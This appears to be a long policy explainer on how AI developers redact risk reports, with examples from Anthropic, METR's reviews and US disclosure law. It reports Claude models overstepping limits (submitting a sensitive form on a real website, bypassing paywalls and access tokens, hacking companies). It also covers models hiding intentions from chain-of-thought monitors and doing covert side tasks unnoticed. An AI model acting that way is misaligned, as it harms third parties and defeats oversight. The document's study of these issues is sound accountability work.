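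| **Governance and who decides** | Roles, powers and senior names | Names of junior staff | An attacker gains nothing by knowing who can stop a release |
| **Test results** | Scores, uncertainty, test conditions and human comparisons | Dangerous answers the model gave | Readers need the results to check the company's conclusion |
| **Test questions** | Their number, subject and difficulty, with a harmless sample | Dangerous questions and any the company will reuse | Publication could teach an attacker and spoil the test |
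| **Existence of a safeguard** | Its purpose and whom it covers | Traps that work only by surprise | Users discover most safeguards by running into them |
| **Measured effectiveness** (contested) | The overall failure rate and the worst one | Which subject has the worst rate | Readers cannot judge a safeguard without results |
| **Settings and triggers** | How often the company tests and changes them | Exact limits, scores and word lists | They help attackers directly and most readers very little |
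| **Security level for model weights** (contested) | The level reached and who confirmed it | Which requirements the company has not met | A level describes strength without describing the building |
| **Network layout, sites and staff** | A statement that every site meets the stated level | Addresses, plans, shifts and suppliers | They are slow to change and easy to combine with other facts |
| **Training methods** (contested) | Methods that make models safer | Methods that make models more capable | The first kind helps other companies prevent harm, while the second can spread dangerous abilities |
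| **Incidents** (contested) | What happened, when, on what scale and with which model | Victims' unrepaired weaknesses | Readers learn whether the safeguards work outside a test |
| **Known gaps** (contested) | Repaired gaps in full, and the seriousness of open ones | Where an open gap is | A repair removes most of the value to an attacker |

Companies already follow some of this advice. In the system card for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic states that extra safeguards block the model from high-risk biology and cybersecurity tasks. On a support page, it lists security work that any user can still do, such as reviewing code for flaws, and explains that qualifying professionals can apply for a version with less blocking. Customers need this information to choose a product, and attackers learn little from it that they couldn't learn by having a request refused.

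### Test results and test questions

A company may shorten a result so much that it becomes wrong. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate AI research. It reported that none of the 16 believed the model had reached the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found this inaccurate, because one of them had never directly answered the question.

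METR also had the wording of the survey, which was not public. The lowest answer an employee could give was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero, so the survey could not show that the risk was very low. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

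Nobody could use the survey questions to attack Anthropic. If the company had published them with a count of the answers, any careful reader could have found both problems. A less detailed statement is acceptable only if a reader who later saw the details would not feel misled.

A test loses its value once a model has trained on its questions, which is a reason to withhold them. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a mechanism Anthropic used to keep certain material out of its training data failed repeatedly, and some evaluations ended up in the data. Models may also read published plans, in training or on the web, so a developer should consider what a model could learn from them about how people test and monitor it.

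### How well a safeguard works

The argument for publishing a safeguard's failure rate is that readers cannot otherwise judge how well it works. A company could describe four layers of filters that still let through a third of dangerous requests. Publishing the rate each year would also show whether the filters were improving.

The argument against publishing the rates is that attackers could use them to choose a model, as they could use scores on biological tests. The danger is greater if a company publishes a separate rate for each subject, because attackers would then know which subject to ask about.

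In an invented example, a company's testers send its filter 1,000 dangerous requests in each of three subjects. The filter misses 2 requests in the first subject, 5 in the second and 83 in the third, or 3% of the 3,000 overall. Publishing only the average would hide the 8.3% failure rate in the third subject, but publishing all three figures with their subjects would show attackers which subject to target.

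The company could instead write, "The filter misses 3% of dangerous requests overall and 8.3% in its weakest subject." Legislators could then ask when the filter would improve in that subject. An attacker would still have to find out which subject it was, and the company could close his accounts while he tried.

He might succeed eventually, so this wording only delays him. But refusing to publish any figure protects the company only slightly more, and it deprives everyone else of the main evidence about the filter. The stronger argument for publishing is that it gives the company's own managers a reason to reduce the 8.3%, because they know the figure will appear in next year's report.

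### Describing security by the attacker it can stop

A developer can use a scale to describe how well its model weights are protected without describing the defences. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues created the scale in a 2024 report for the research organisation RAND. They identified 38 distinct ways attackers might steal the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. They then estimated which kinds of attacker could use each method, from opportunistic criminals to well-funded state operations.

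The result was five security levels. According to the talk *Security*, a level 1 system can stop only amateurs, while a level 3 system can resist criminal syndicates or insiders. A level 5 system could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable state attackers, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*.

Companies have already begun to use the scale in their plans. Google DeepMind, for example, promised "Security Level 2+", and thezvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's policy names level 4 in its recommendations for the whole industry. Readers also need to know what level a company has reached, because a recommendation or a target shows only what the company thinks is desirable.

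In its May 2025 report on its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic grouped its security measures by type, such as access controls and audits. Most legislators could not tell from such a list whether the measures would stop a criminal gang. The statement "We have reached level 3" would tell them that without revealing where any server is.

Critics could reply that publishing a low security level invites attacks. If a company announces in June that it has reached level 2 and expects to reach level 3 in December, a criminal syndicate learns that it has six months to attack before security improves. A company could also overrate its own security, and a single number doesn't show whether its offices are less secure than its data centre.

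These are good reasons to have an outside body confirm the level, and to base it on the weakest place where anyone could steal the weights, but they are weaker reasons to keep the level secret. A syndicate able to steal model weights would probably investigate the target for itself, whereas customers and legislators can learn that a powerful model is poorly protected only if the company publishes the level. A company that falls below the level it promised might reasonably wait a few months before saying so publicly, if it tells the government immediately and uses the time to fix its security.

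### One paragraph in three versions

An invented paragraph shows how much the wording matters. A developer's security team drafts this for its published plan:

> We keep the weights of our strongest model in Tulsa and Bergen. Any copy larger than 40 gigabytes needs approval from two of the nine people on the storage team. In May, four outside testers spent three weeks trying to copy the weights. They succeeded once, because a backup server in Bergen did not require the second approval. We will replace the server by September 30. The head of security reported the result to the board on June 4.

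An editor who asked the four questions about each sentence might produce a coarser version:

> Two people must approve any large copy of our strongest model's weights. In May, four outside testers spent three weeks trying to copy the weights and succeeded once. We will correct the fault by September 30 and explain it by October 31. The head of security reported the result to the board on June 4.

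A nervous lawyer might prefer this:

> We keep the weights of our strongest model in [removed]. Any copy larger than [removed] needs approval from [removed]. In May, [removed]. The head of security reported the result to the board on June 4.

A thief would much prefer the first version because he would learn which cities to visit, how many employees he might try to bribe and which machine has a fault. The company could replace the machine by September, but it could not quickly move to another city. From the coarse version he would learn only that skilled testers got in once in three weeks and that a fault exists somewhere until September 30. This might encourage a gang a little, but an intelligence service would probably be trying already.

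A legislator loses almost nothing by reading the coarse version. She can still see that the company hired outsiders, that they succeeded and that the board knows. In October she can check whether the explanation appeared. A customer deciding whether to trust the company with a confidential project can see the same things.

An outside security researcher has to wait until October for the full version, which would let her judge whether replacing one server was enough or whether the company should check every system for the same fault. A rival's security team also misses a warning that its own backup servers may have the fault, but the company could send that warning privately.

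The heavily redacted version protects the company from the thief only slightly better than the coarse one, but the legislator and the customer can no longer tell whether the testers failed, succeeded once or stole the weights repeatedly. The remaining sentence about the board makes the company look careful even though it did badly on the test, so a reader who trusts the company will probably assume that it passed.

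Publishing the coarse version instead of the full one withholds most of what a thief wants and still gives the public most of the information it needs. Publishing only the redacted version would add relatively little security and withhold most of that public information.

### Incidents that involve other people

A developer has less freedom when an incident affects someone else. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

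Anthropic did not name the organisations involved, because doing so could have exposed weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked it not to. It also gave less detail about each case than it otherwise would have. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

Security is a reason to leave out an organisation's name only until it has repaired the weakness. The organisation may still want privacy after that, which is understandable for a small business but less so for a government agency, because voters may want to know that an AI model misused its website. So Anthropic could name the agencies once they have made repairs.

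Members of Congress have asked for much more detail about three earlier incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked companies. In August, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. In a later letter, the office asked what instructions Anthropic had given the models, what their written reasoning showed, and how close one model had come to obtaining funds.

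Full logs could show other attackers how to break into the same companies, so Anthropic has a good reason not to publish them. However, readers can't tell who was at fault without knowing what the models had been asked to do. If a model hacked a company after being told to attack anything it found, the operator was careless, but if it had been told to stay inside a test, the model disobeyed. Anthropic could publish the relevant instructions with names and technical steps removed, and give the full logs to investigators privately.

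When an incident involves someone who misused a model, a developer can refer to them by a code name. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) gives such groups its own labels and estimates how much faster or more widely they could work with AI. Readers learn how criminals use the models without the company having to accuse anyone by name.

Sometimes a company leaves out an incident altogether when it could have published an outline. Anthropic had one of its models, Mythos 5, review part of its August risk report before publication, with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model wrote in its review that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that was among the most informative about how its models behave, and that it could have included an abstracted version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The question about less specific statements is meant to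 identify cases like this.

### A gap that Anthropic disclosed after closing it

The same risk report contains the best recent example of a company publishing a serious weakness. Anthropic began running filters against biological weapons on its models in May 2025, but until April 2026 the filters covered none of the traffic on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges.

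A setting intended only for internal use had turned off the blocking, according to passages that The Next Web quotes. It had also turned off the logging, so the traffic never reached its reviewers. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of these vendors could not have screened out even some of the less sophisticated people Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

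After finding the gap, Anthropic used another of its models to search everything the contractors had written. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and 378 came from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get dangerous answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. A few conversations could have had both harmless and harmful uses.

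Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased the real risk. But it wrote that the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". It raised the risk rating in its February report, which had not considered the contractor platforms, from "very low" to "low".

If Anthropic had described the gap while it was open, it would have told a dangerous person where to apply for work. Once Anthropic turned the filters on, an attacker could no longer use the information against the company, but readers still needed it because they had been relying on a rating that the company now considered wrong.

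Readers needed to know about the eleven months, the 50,000 people and the logging failure to see how serious the mistake was. The statement "We found and corrected a gap in our safeguards on an internal platform" would have been true, but it could equally describe a gap that involved ten people and lasted an afternoon.

The disclosure has earned Anthropic some credit. The blogger thezvi had expected mistakes at least as bad, but had not expected the company to report them all. The praise was conditional on Anthropic "not silently omitting the worst of it", which readers of the public version cannot check.

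The timing deserves more criticism than the contents. Anthropic corrected the gap in April but did not publish the report until August 14, so for about four months the public could still read a "very low" rating that did not reflect the gap. The company needed some of that time to search the conversations, but it could have added a short correction to the old report as soon as it knew the rating was wrong, rather than waiting for its next regular report.

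The disclosure was also easy to miss, because it appeared in the fourth section of a 186-page document and most news coverage led with a different risk rating. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a commentary for security specialists, calls the change to the February rating "quiet". A company that corrects an earlier safety claim should do so both on the first page and next to the original claim.

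Anthropic says it published such failures partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. This is a strong argument for openness, since several companies may hire through the same vendors. But a developer should warn its rivals before it tells the public, as the California report advises, because a rival with the same gap would need a few weeks to close it before attackers read about it.

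### Gaps that are still open

Publishing weaknesses that a company has not repaired raises the same dispute as publishing unpatched software flaws. Secrecy keeps attackers from learning about the weaknesses, but it also leaves customers unwarned and reduces the pressure on the company to make repairs.

A company can often satisfy both sides by disclosing how serious a gap is and its repair date, but not its location. It can sometimes say more, depending on who could exploit the gap. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reveals that the company is still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running AI agents with weaker protections. Outsiders cannot exploit this because they have no access to the company's internal systems, and the employees who could exploit it probably knew already.

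A company may never close some of the gaps in its safeguards. In a report on its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic acknowledges that its protection is weaker against threats where a small amount of help from a model would be enough. Its protection is also weaker against approaches to such weapons that it has not focused on, though it considers these threats less likely. The statement names no weapon or method, so it helps an attacker very little, but a government can learn from it which kind of danger it cannot leave to the company.

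A company should describe a limitation of this kind in general terms from the start and give the details to officials who can reduce the danger in some other way.

### Trade secrets

The first of the four questions does not work for a trade secret, because the company is guarding against a competitor. The developer instead has to weigh what a rival would gain from publication against what the public would lose from secrecy, as Anthropic says it did in a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic gets all the commercial benefit of secrecy and bears only part of the public's loss, so it is poorly placed to make the comparison alone.

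Companies have legitimate secrets, including the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. Stealing a model's weights requires copying an enormous file, but an employee can give away some techniques in a brief conversation. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways such knowledge could leak. It warns that a developer could lose its lead as a result and that, in some cases, a leak could make dangerous abilities easier for others to build.

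A developer should withhold a training method if publishing it would let a careless company build a model that can design weapons, even if the method has no commercial value. The developer should give public safety as the reason and be ready to explain the danger to an outsider.

Whether to publish methods that make models safer is more contested. A company may argue that it will spend less on safety research if competitors can copy the results for free. It may also worry that publishing its safety methods would reveal something about how it trains its models in general. These arguments have some force, but copying a good safeguard makes the public safer, unlike copying a purely commercial technique.

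Suppose a developer finds a way to cut the cost of monitoring its models from $4 million a month to $1 million. If it keeps the method secret, it saves $3 million a month that its competitors still have to spend. A smaller competitor that cannot afford $4 million may monitor only a quarter of its traffic. The first company's secrecy then puts the public at risk, because three-quarters of the competitor's traffic goes unmonitored. The first company could instead license the method cheaply, or publish it after benefiting from the savings for a year.

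The company should publish how much of its own traffic it monitors and how often the monitoring misses something, even if it keeps the method secret. Protecting trade secrets can justify withholding how a safeguard works, but it is a poor reason to withhold the results, because a rival can't copy a method from its failure rate.

Bommasani and colleagues suggest two further limits on withholding. A developer can publish what its competitors already know with little or no commercial cost, even if its lawyers consider it confidential. If information is too sensitive to publish, the developer can still give it to the government, as long as officials can keep it secure.

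They also describe what can happen when companies alone decide what the public learns about their products. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, but kept the results secret and paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. The results were valuable to the companies as secrets, but they were also what smokers most needed to know. Much of the evidence came out only when people sued.

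## What did outside reviewers find when they checked an AI developer's redactions?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked Anthropic's redactions in two reports and agreed with nearly all of them. It was more critical of information that Anthropic left out without marking a redaction. In May 2026, it reviewed a section that had no redactions and found that the published evidence did not establish Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic invited METR to do these reviews. Its own rules require such reviews only in rare cases.

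### When Anthropic has to accept a review

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four reasons for redacting a risk report: harm, trade secrets, legal duties and privacy. Since July 2026, the policy has also included a promise to disclose every redaction. Anthropic says it had already done so in its previous report.

An outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". A model is highly capable if it crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, either because it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or because the automation of research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. A report is significantly redacted if the redactions remove information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall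 risk, so that someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully say whether they agreed with Anthropic.

Any one of four parties can decide that an Anthropic report is significantly redacted: the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Outsiders cannot make that decision because they have not read the missing text. Employees can raise concerns, but fewer of them now see the full report. Before July, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to receive it unredacted. Anthropic now promises that version to at least 200 employees and gives the rest one with minimal redactions, because it considers some of the information too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

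These conditions leave large gaps. If a model could do the work of a world-leading bioweapons specialist but could not automate AI research, Anthropic could remove most of its report on the model without having to accept a review. GovAI criticised the narrow conditions soon after Anthropic introduced them in February 2026, and wrote that for the time being the company would be "grading its own homework". In April Anthropic gave the Trust the power to request a review of any risk report, in public or in private. The Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report, according to the blogger thezvi, who thought it should at least do so next time.

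Anthropic chooses the reviewer after consulting the board, and the Trust must approve the choice. A reviewer must know how tests of AI models can mislead and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Nobody who works on or supervises the review may have a relative, partner or housemate at the company. Under the policy, reviewers should also have good reasons to be candid, which excludes groups whose success depends "entirely" on AI companies continuing to work with them.

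The reviewer can read the whole report, apart from anything that Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or keep its legal rights. Anthropic says it would not withhold something from a reviewer merely because it was sensitive or might leak. But it may divide the report between several reviewers, as long as at least one of them reads each part. It makes sense to give the biology to biologists, but outsiders may then be unable to notice that a passage removed from one chapter contradicts a claim in another.

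The reviewer receives the report within a week of the board receiving it and has 30 days to comment. By then the chief executive has already approved it. Anthropic hopes the review will eventually be finished before the board sees the report, which would give the directors a second opinion while they discuss it.

### Four questions about a redaction

The policy lists four things a reviewer should judge about the redactions, without revealing what they hide. Anthropic put the same four to METR in 2025:

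- **Scope:** what kind of information did the company remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reasons the company gave the public?
- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in openness?
- **Materiality:** do any of the redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report?

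The invented developer described earlier removed the result of its failed drill "to protect cybersecurity". A reviewer could answer that the balance was poor, because the developer had removed a whole sentence about a security test when its reason justified removing only the number of days. The redaction was also material, because the reviewer disputed the developer's claim that its alarms sound whenever anyone copies the weights.

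The reviewer could publish all of this without mentioning the nineteen days. A frank answer about materiality would still reveal something, because readers would guess that the drill had gone badly. But the public would learn that an important claim was doubtful, and a thief would still not know how to get past the alarms.

The question about materiality covers only a reviewer's disagreements, but hidden text can also be the reason a reviewer agrees with a company. The public then has to accept the conclusion without seeing the evidence for it, as happened in METR's first review.

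### A summary added at METR's request

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic gave METR both the full report and the redacted version, so METR could compare them.

The redactions were fairly small and covered how Anthropic filters its training data and trains its models, how the models differ between generations, and how its internal research was going. METR agreed that all of them fitted Anthropic's two stated reasons, misuse and commercial sensitivity. It thought that publishing the missing details would have done little to improve openness or safety, and might have done harm.

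METR also confirmed that Anthropic had marked each redaction where it occurred, so a reader who trusts METR can be confident that the company did not quietly change other passages. California's law does not require such marks.

METR did ask for one improvement. Anthropic had removed its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, along with details of how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR needed this information to decide whether the report's conclusions also applied to Opus 4.1, so it recommended that Anthropic summarize what it had removed. The final version says that Anthropic gave METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" (a measure combining computing power with improvements in algorithms) and some details of how the two Opus models differed.

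METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the estimate and the details themselves, which were the only redacted material that affected METR's assessment. Readers know what kind of evidence persuaded METR but cannot check it, and METR could not directly verify the compute estimates either.

The most useful discovery was unrelated to redactions. It came when METR asked Anthropic how much training had put pressure on the models' chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. A model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep them out of its reasoning, where monitors look for them. Anthropic first answered that the pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that this might be wrong and revised parts of its report.

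A reviewer who only compared the two versions would have missed this mistake, because Anthropic did not yet know the right answer and so neither version contained it. METR tried to guard against other mistakes by interviewing employees who had not seen the company's answers to METR's questions. By the time it published, it had interviewed only one, whose account was broadly consistent with Anthropic's.

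### Five redactions and two dozen questions

In February 2026, Anthropic asked METR to review another report on sabotage, about Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic revised the report after reading METR's first comments. METR (2026) published a review of each version in March, so readers can see which criticisms Anthropic addressed. The revisions led METR to drop two significant issues and six minor ones.

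The report contained five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR assessed these reasons in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered the revised version. Anthropic gave "intellectual property protection" as the reason for four redactions. METR accepted this, although one of the four passages was commercially sensitive rather than intellectual property. Anthropic labelled the fifth "public safety". METR would have preferred "public safety and operational security", which would have told readers that the company was also protecting its own operations.

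METR concluded that publishing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic and done little to improve the public's understanding of the risk. It added that Anthropic could have published some of the information in one passage with little downside. METR did not say which passage, so readers cannot tell whether Anthropic later published that information.

The redacted text had little influence on METR's conclusions. METR learned more from private correspondence, in which it asked Anthropic to clarify or expand on more than two dozen points. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to check whether its training tasks rewarded a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of the tasks, and that staff had looked at these and found them no more worrying than the rest. This and other information persuaded METR to downgrade a significant issue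 to a minor one.

Another private answer concerned a test of whether the model could carry out a suspicious side task during ordinary work without being noticed. Anthropic had published a high score, but it then told METR that the experiments had some methodological problems and that the model would probably do worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

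Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide the problem with this test, since the correction made its model look less dangerous, but readers of its report would not have learned about the problem. METR mentioned it in its own review but did not judge whether Anthropic should have included this or any other private information in the report, a matter the four questions do not cover.

### A section with nothing to uncover

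METR's next review, published in May 2026, assessed one section of Anthropic's February risk report, on the danger that AI models could automate scientific research. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions in that section. Other parts did have redactions. The report's contents page has an entry that reads only "Appendix redacted", with no title.

METR found the evidence in the section inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had been able to rely only on the original report. The section would still have passed easily if METR had answered only the four questions, because nothing in it was redacted.

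Anthropic's case rested mainly on its survey of 16 employees, in which the lowest answer option covered every probability below 50%. METR found further problems in the unpublished questions. Employees read at the start that the survey was one of the company's main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached the threshold. One table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months. METR thought this wording might encourage people to underestimate the model.

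Five employees had at first given answers that implied a higher risk. Anthropic contacted them individually to clarify what they meant, but did not do the same with those who gave the reassuring answer. METR saw no sign that anyone had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only Anthropic's summaries of the conversations. It recommended a larger survey with more neutral wording and a lowest answer option such as "below 1%".

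The section also relied on other unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own tests and its monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. Some of what Anthropic shared privately made METR less concerned. But to agree with the company, METR still needed outside evidence, including months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research.

A report with no redactions can therefore be less informative than one with several. Anthropic marked the redaction of its compute estimate in 2025, so METR could ask for a summary. Anthropic also summarized the survey in a sentence, but because nothing marked this, readers could not know that the wording mattered.

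Reviewers could deal with this by answering a fifth question, about which unpublished facts changed their view and whether the company should have published them. METR already tries to indicate where private information influenced its opinion, so it would only have to add whether the company had a good reason to leave that information out. It is hard to think of a good reason for leaving out the survey questions.

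Asking a fifth question would not uncover facts that the company itself doesn't know. Anthropic's February report also did not account for the contractor platforms where the company's filters against biological weapons were switched off, and reviewers could not have discovered this by reading, however much they read.

### What the companies could do to METR's text

A reviewer's own report can leave things out. METR had signed a nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, so the company read each review before publication. This led to no changes in the October 2025 and May 2026 reviews. In the March 2026 review, METR reworded one minor point that revealed too much about how Anthropic had trained Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews.

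OpenAI had a similar opportunity when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it redacted from the evaluation: details of a checklist on which OpenAI had confirmed certain facts, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background on an interim report. Sato said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

METR had more freedom in a larger project, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its confidential facts could appear in public. None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before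 publication, and METR made minor edits after reading their comments.

| | Anthropic reviews, March and May 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Removing confidential details** | Anthropic could require it | Each company could require it for its own details |
| **Telling readers about removals** | METR could disclose any removal | METR noted only those it thought highly relevant to its conclusions |
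| **Blocking publication** | Anthropic could veto the review | No company could veto the report |
| **Abandoning the review unnoticed** | Difficult, because METR could say publicly that the review was under way | Possible until a company approved the use of its confidential information |

Under the new terms, a company could no longer suppress METR's conclusions about the whole industry, but it could leave the project silently. If six companies had joined and the two with the most embarrassing results had dropped out, readers would have seen a report on the other four and might have thought the industry safer than it was. METR does not say that this happened, and presumably the terms would have prevented it from saying so. It could avoid the problem next time by naming the participants on the first day.

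METR states at the top of the report that, except where the text notes otherwise, no company redacted anything important to METR's conclusions. Other reviewers could usefully copy this statement, because it is short and they can be held to it. But it depends on what METR considers important. METR acknowledges that this was a subjective decision, and that companies removed a number of interesting details supporting METR's main claims without any note in the text.

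METR was unusually open about why it accepted these terms. Its work depends on good relationships with the companies, and it says this influenced the project's design and smaller decisions. It offered the silent exit partly for this reason. It objected to redactions only when it thought it had a fairly strong case. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

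Some of these choices would be reasonable for any author, since authors should not publish claims that are hard to defend. The reluctance to object to redactions is more worrying, because the public needs reviewers to judge redactions. One reader commented beneath METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. METR stands by its conclusions but says the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

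This is awkward for Anthropic's policy that reviewers should have reasons to be candid. METR may well satisfy the policy's wording, because it does not say that its success depends entirely on the companies. But it describes a milder pressure from depending on them, and any other reviewer who needs a company's permission to read its documents would probably feel it too.

### One reviewer, by invitation

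METR has shown some independence from Anthropic. It publicly called the company's evidence inadequate, even though Anthropic could have blocked publication. That is a good reason to believe METR when it calls Anthropic's redactions reasonable.

The reviews of Anthropic's redactions give much less reason to trust those of other developers. Anthropic volunteered for the reviews and knew that an outsider would compare its public text with the original. A company that used redactions to hide embarrassing results would be unlikely to invite that comparison. The other three companies in the Frontier Risk Report let METR see confidential information, but METR was assessing their use of AI agents and did not review redactions in the companies' published plans.

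The number of redactions was also small. If 30% of a developer's redactions were unjustified, a reviewer who read five at random would have a 17% chance of finding nothing wrong. METR read every redaction in the March report, so its findings are good evidence about that report, but they are weaker evidence about what Anthropic will do in the next one.

A different reviewer might also have judged the same passages more harshly. When RAND studied public maps, mapping experts and targeting specialists disagreed widely about which maps were sensitive. METR specialises in testing AI models and may be less able to judge how much a rival would gain from a training method. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's own model complained in August about a completely redacted incident. That complaint was stronger than any objection METR raised to a single redaction in these reviews.

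In its April 2026 risk report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic promised to show the redacted text to some external reviewers and ask whether the redactions were appropriate. If Anthropic gave the same passages to two reviewers working independently and published both answers, readers could see how much the judgment depends on the reviewer.

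## Who else could check, and with what powers?

No outsider in the United States has everything needed to check a developer's redactions: the full text, enough expertise, independence from the company and the power to order publication. Judges and a federal appeals panel can make the government release its secrets, but they have little authority over a company's private documents. Auditors and evaluators who work inside a company can read those documents but cannot force it to publish more. Employees know the most, but SB 53's own protection for whistleblowers covers only some of them.

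### Judges and the Vaughn index

Under the Freedom of Information Act, anyone can ask a US federal agency for its records. The agency may withhold information on nine grounds, including national security and trade secrets, but it must release whatever it can reasonably separate from the withheld parts. A requester who thinks the agency has withheld too much can sue. The judge then reviews the decision afresh, and the agency must justify what it withheld.

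The requester has to argue about text that only the other side has read. A federal appeals court in Washington addressed this problem in *Vaughn v. Rosen* in 1973. Robert Vaughn, a law professor, had asked for government reports on how agencies managed their staff, and the government had refused, giving only general reasons. The court required it to list each part it was withholding and give a specific reason for each. Lawyers now call such a list a Vaughn index.

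For the invented developer's failed drill, an entry might read, "Page 31, one sentence of 17 words. Result of a drill on theft by employees. Withheld because the duration of the theft would show a thief how slowly to copy." A critic could immediately object that this reason justifies withholding only the duration, not the rest of the sentence. California's law lets a developer describe its redactions without giving their location or length, so critics there may have nothing this specific to challenge.

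If the index leaves doubts, the judge can inspect the documents in private, without the requester's lawyers. Congress made clear in 1974 that this power covers classified documents, after the Supreme Court ruled that it did not. Judges don't have to use the power, and in a large case they may read only a sample.

Judges usually side with the agency. Paul Verkuil, a law professor, studied federal district court decisions from the 1990s and found that judges reversed agencies in only about 10% of freedom of information cases, across all grounds for withholding. On national security, judges tend to defer even more, asking whether the agency's prediction of harm is plausible rather than whether they would have predicted the same. The low reversal rate doesn't prove that the other refusals were justified, since few judges know enough about intelligence work to contradict an official who swears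 that a detail is dangerous.

The Freedom of Information Act covers only records that federal agencies hold, so a journalist cannot use it to get a framework from a developer. Even if an agency had the full text, it would probably refuse to release it. In 2019 the Supreme Court read the exemption for confidential business information broadly, and companies no longer have to show that publication would do them substantial competitive harm. But a California judge hearing a case under SB 53 could borrow the methods that courts use in cases under the act: an itemised list of what was withheld, a private reading of the full text, and a search for the parts that the developer could safely publish.

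### The classification appeals panel

The US government also has a panel of insiders who can overrule an agency. The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which President Clinton created in 1995, consists of senior officials from several departments, the National Archives and the intelligence agencies. Someone who wants a classified document first asks the agency responsible for it, then appeals within that agency, and then appeals to the panel. If the panel votes for release, the agency's head can prevent it only by appealing to the president.

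In its first two decades, the panel released at least some of the withheld text in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the documents it decided. This rate doesn't show how often agencies are wrong overall, because people choose which refusals to appeal. Suppose agencies withhold 10,000 documents and are wrong about 500 of them, or 5%. If experienced historians appeal 100 refusals, including 70 of the 500 wrong ones, the panel will overrule the agencies 70% of the time. Many of the documents are also decades old, so the original danger may have passed. The rate also includes any document released in part, even if most of it stays secret.

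The panel's figure is still far above the 10% for judges. The two figures are not directly comparable, but expertise probably explains part of the gap, because an official who handles secrets every day can tell when a colleague in another department is exaggerating.

The panel cannot review an AI developer's plan, because the plan is not a classified government document. A similar panel for AI would need its own law, and members who understand AI security but don't work for the developer or a rival. Few people meet both conditions for long. Since contributing to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's law, one person has joined Anthropic, another OpenAI and a third California's Office of Emergency Services.

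### Auditors in the states and the European Union

In September 2026 California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing. Senate Bill 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and Assembly Bill 1405 sets standards for auditors' independence and integrity (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The state must open a registry of auditors by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which both laws define as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

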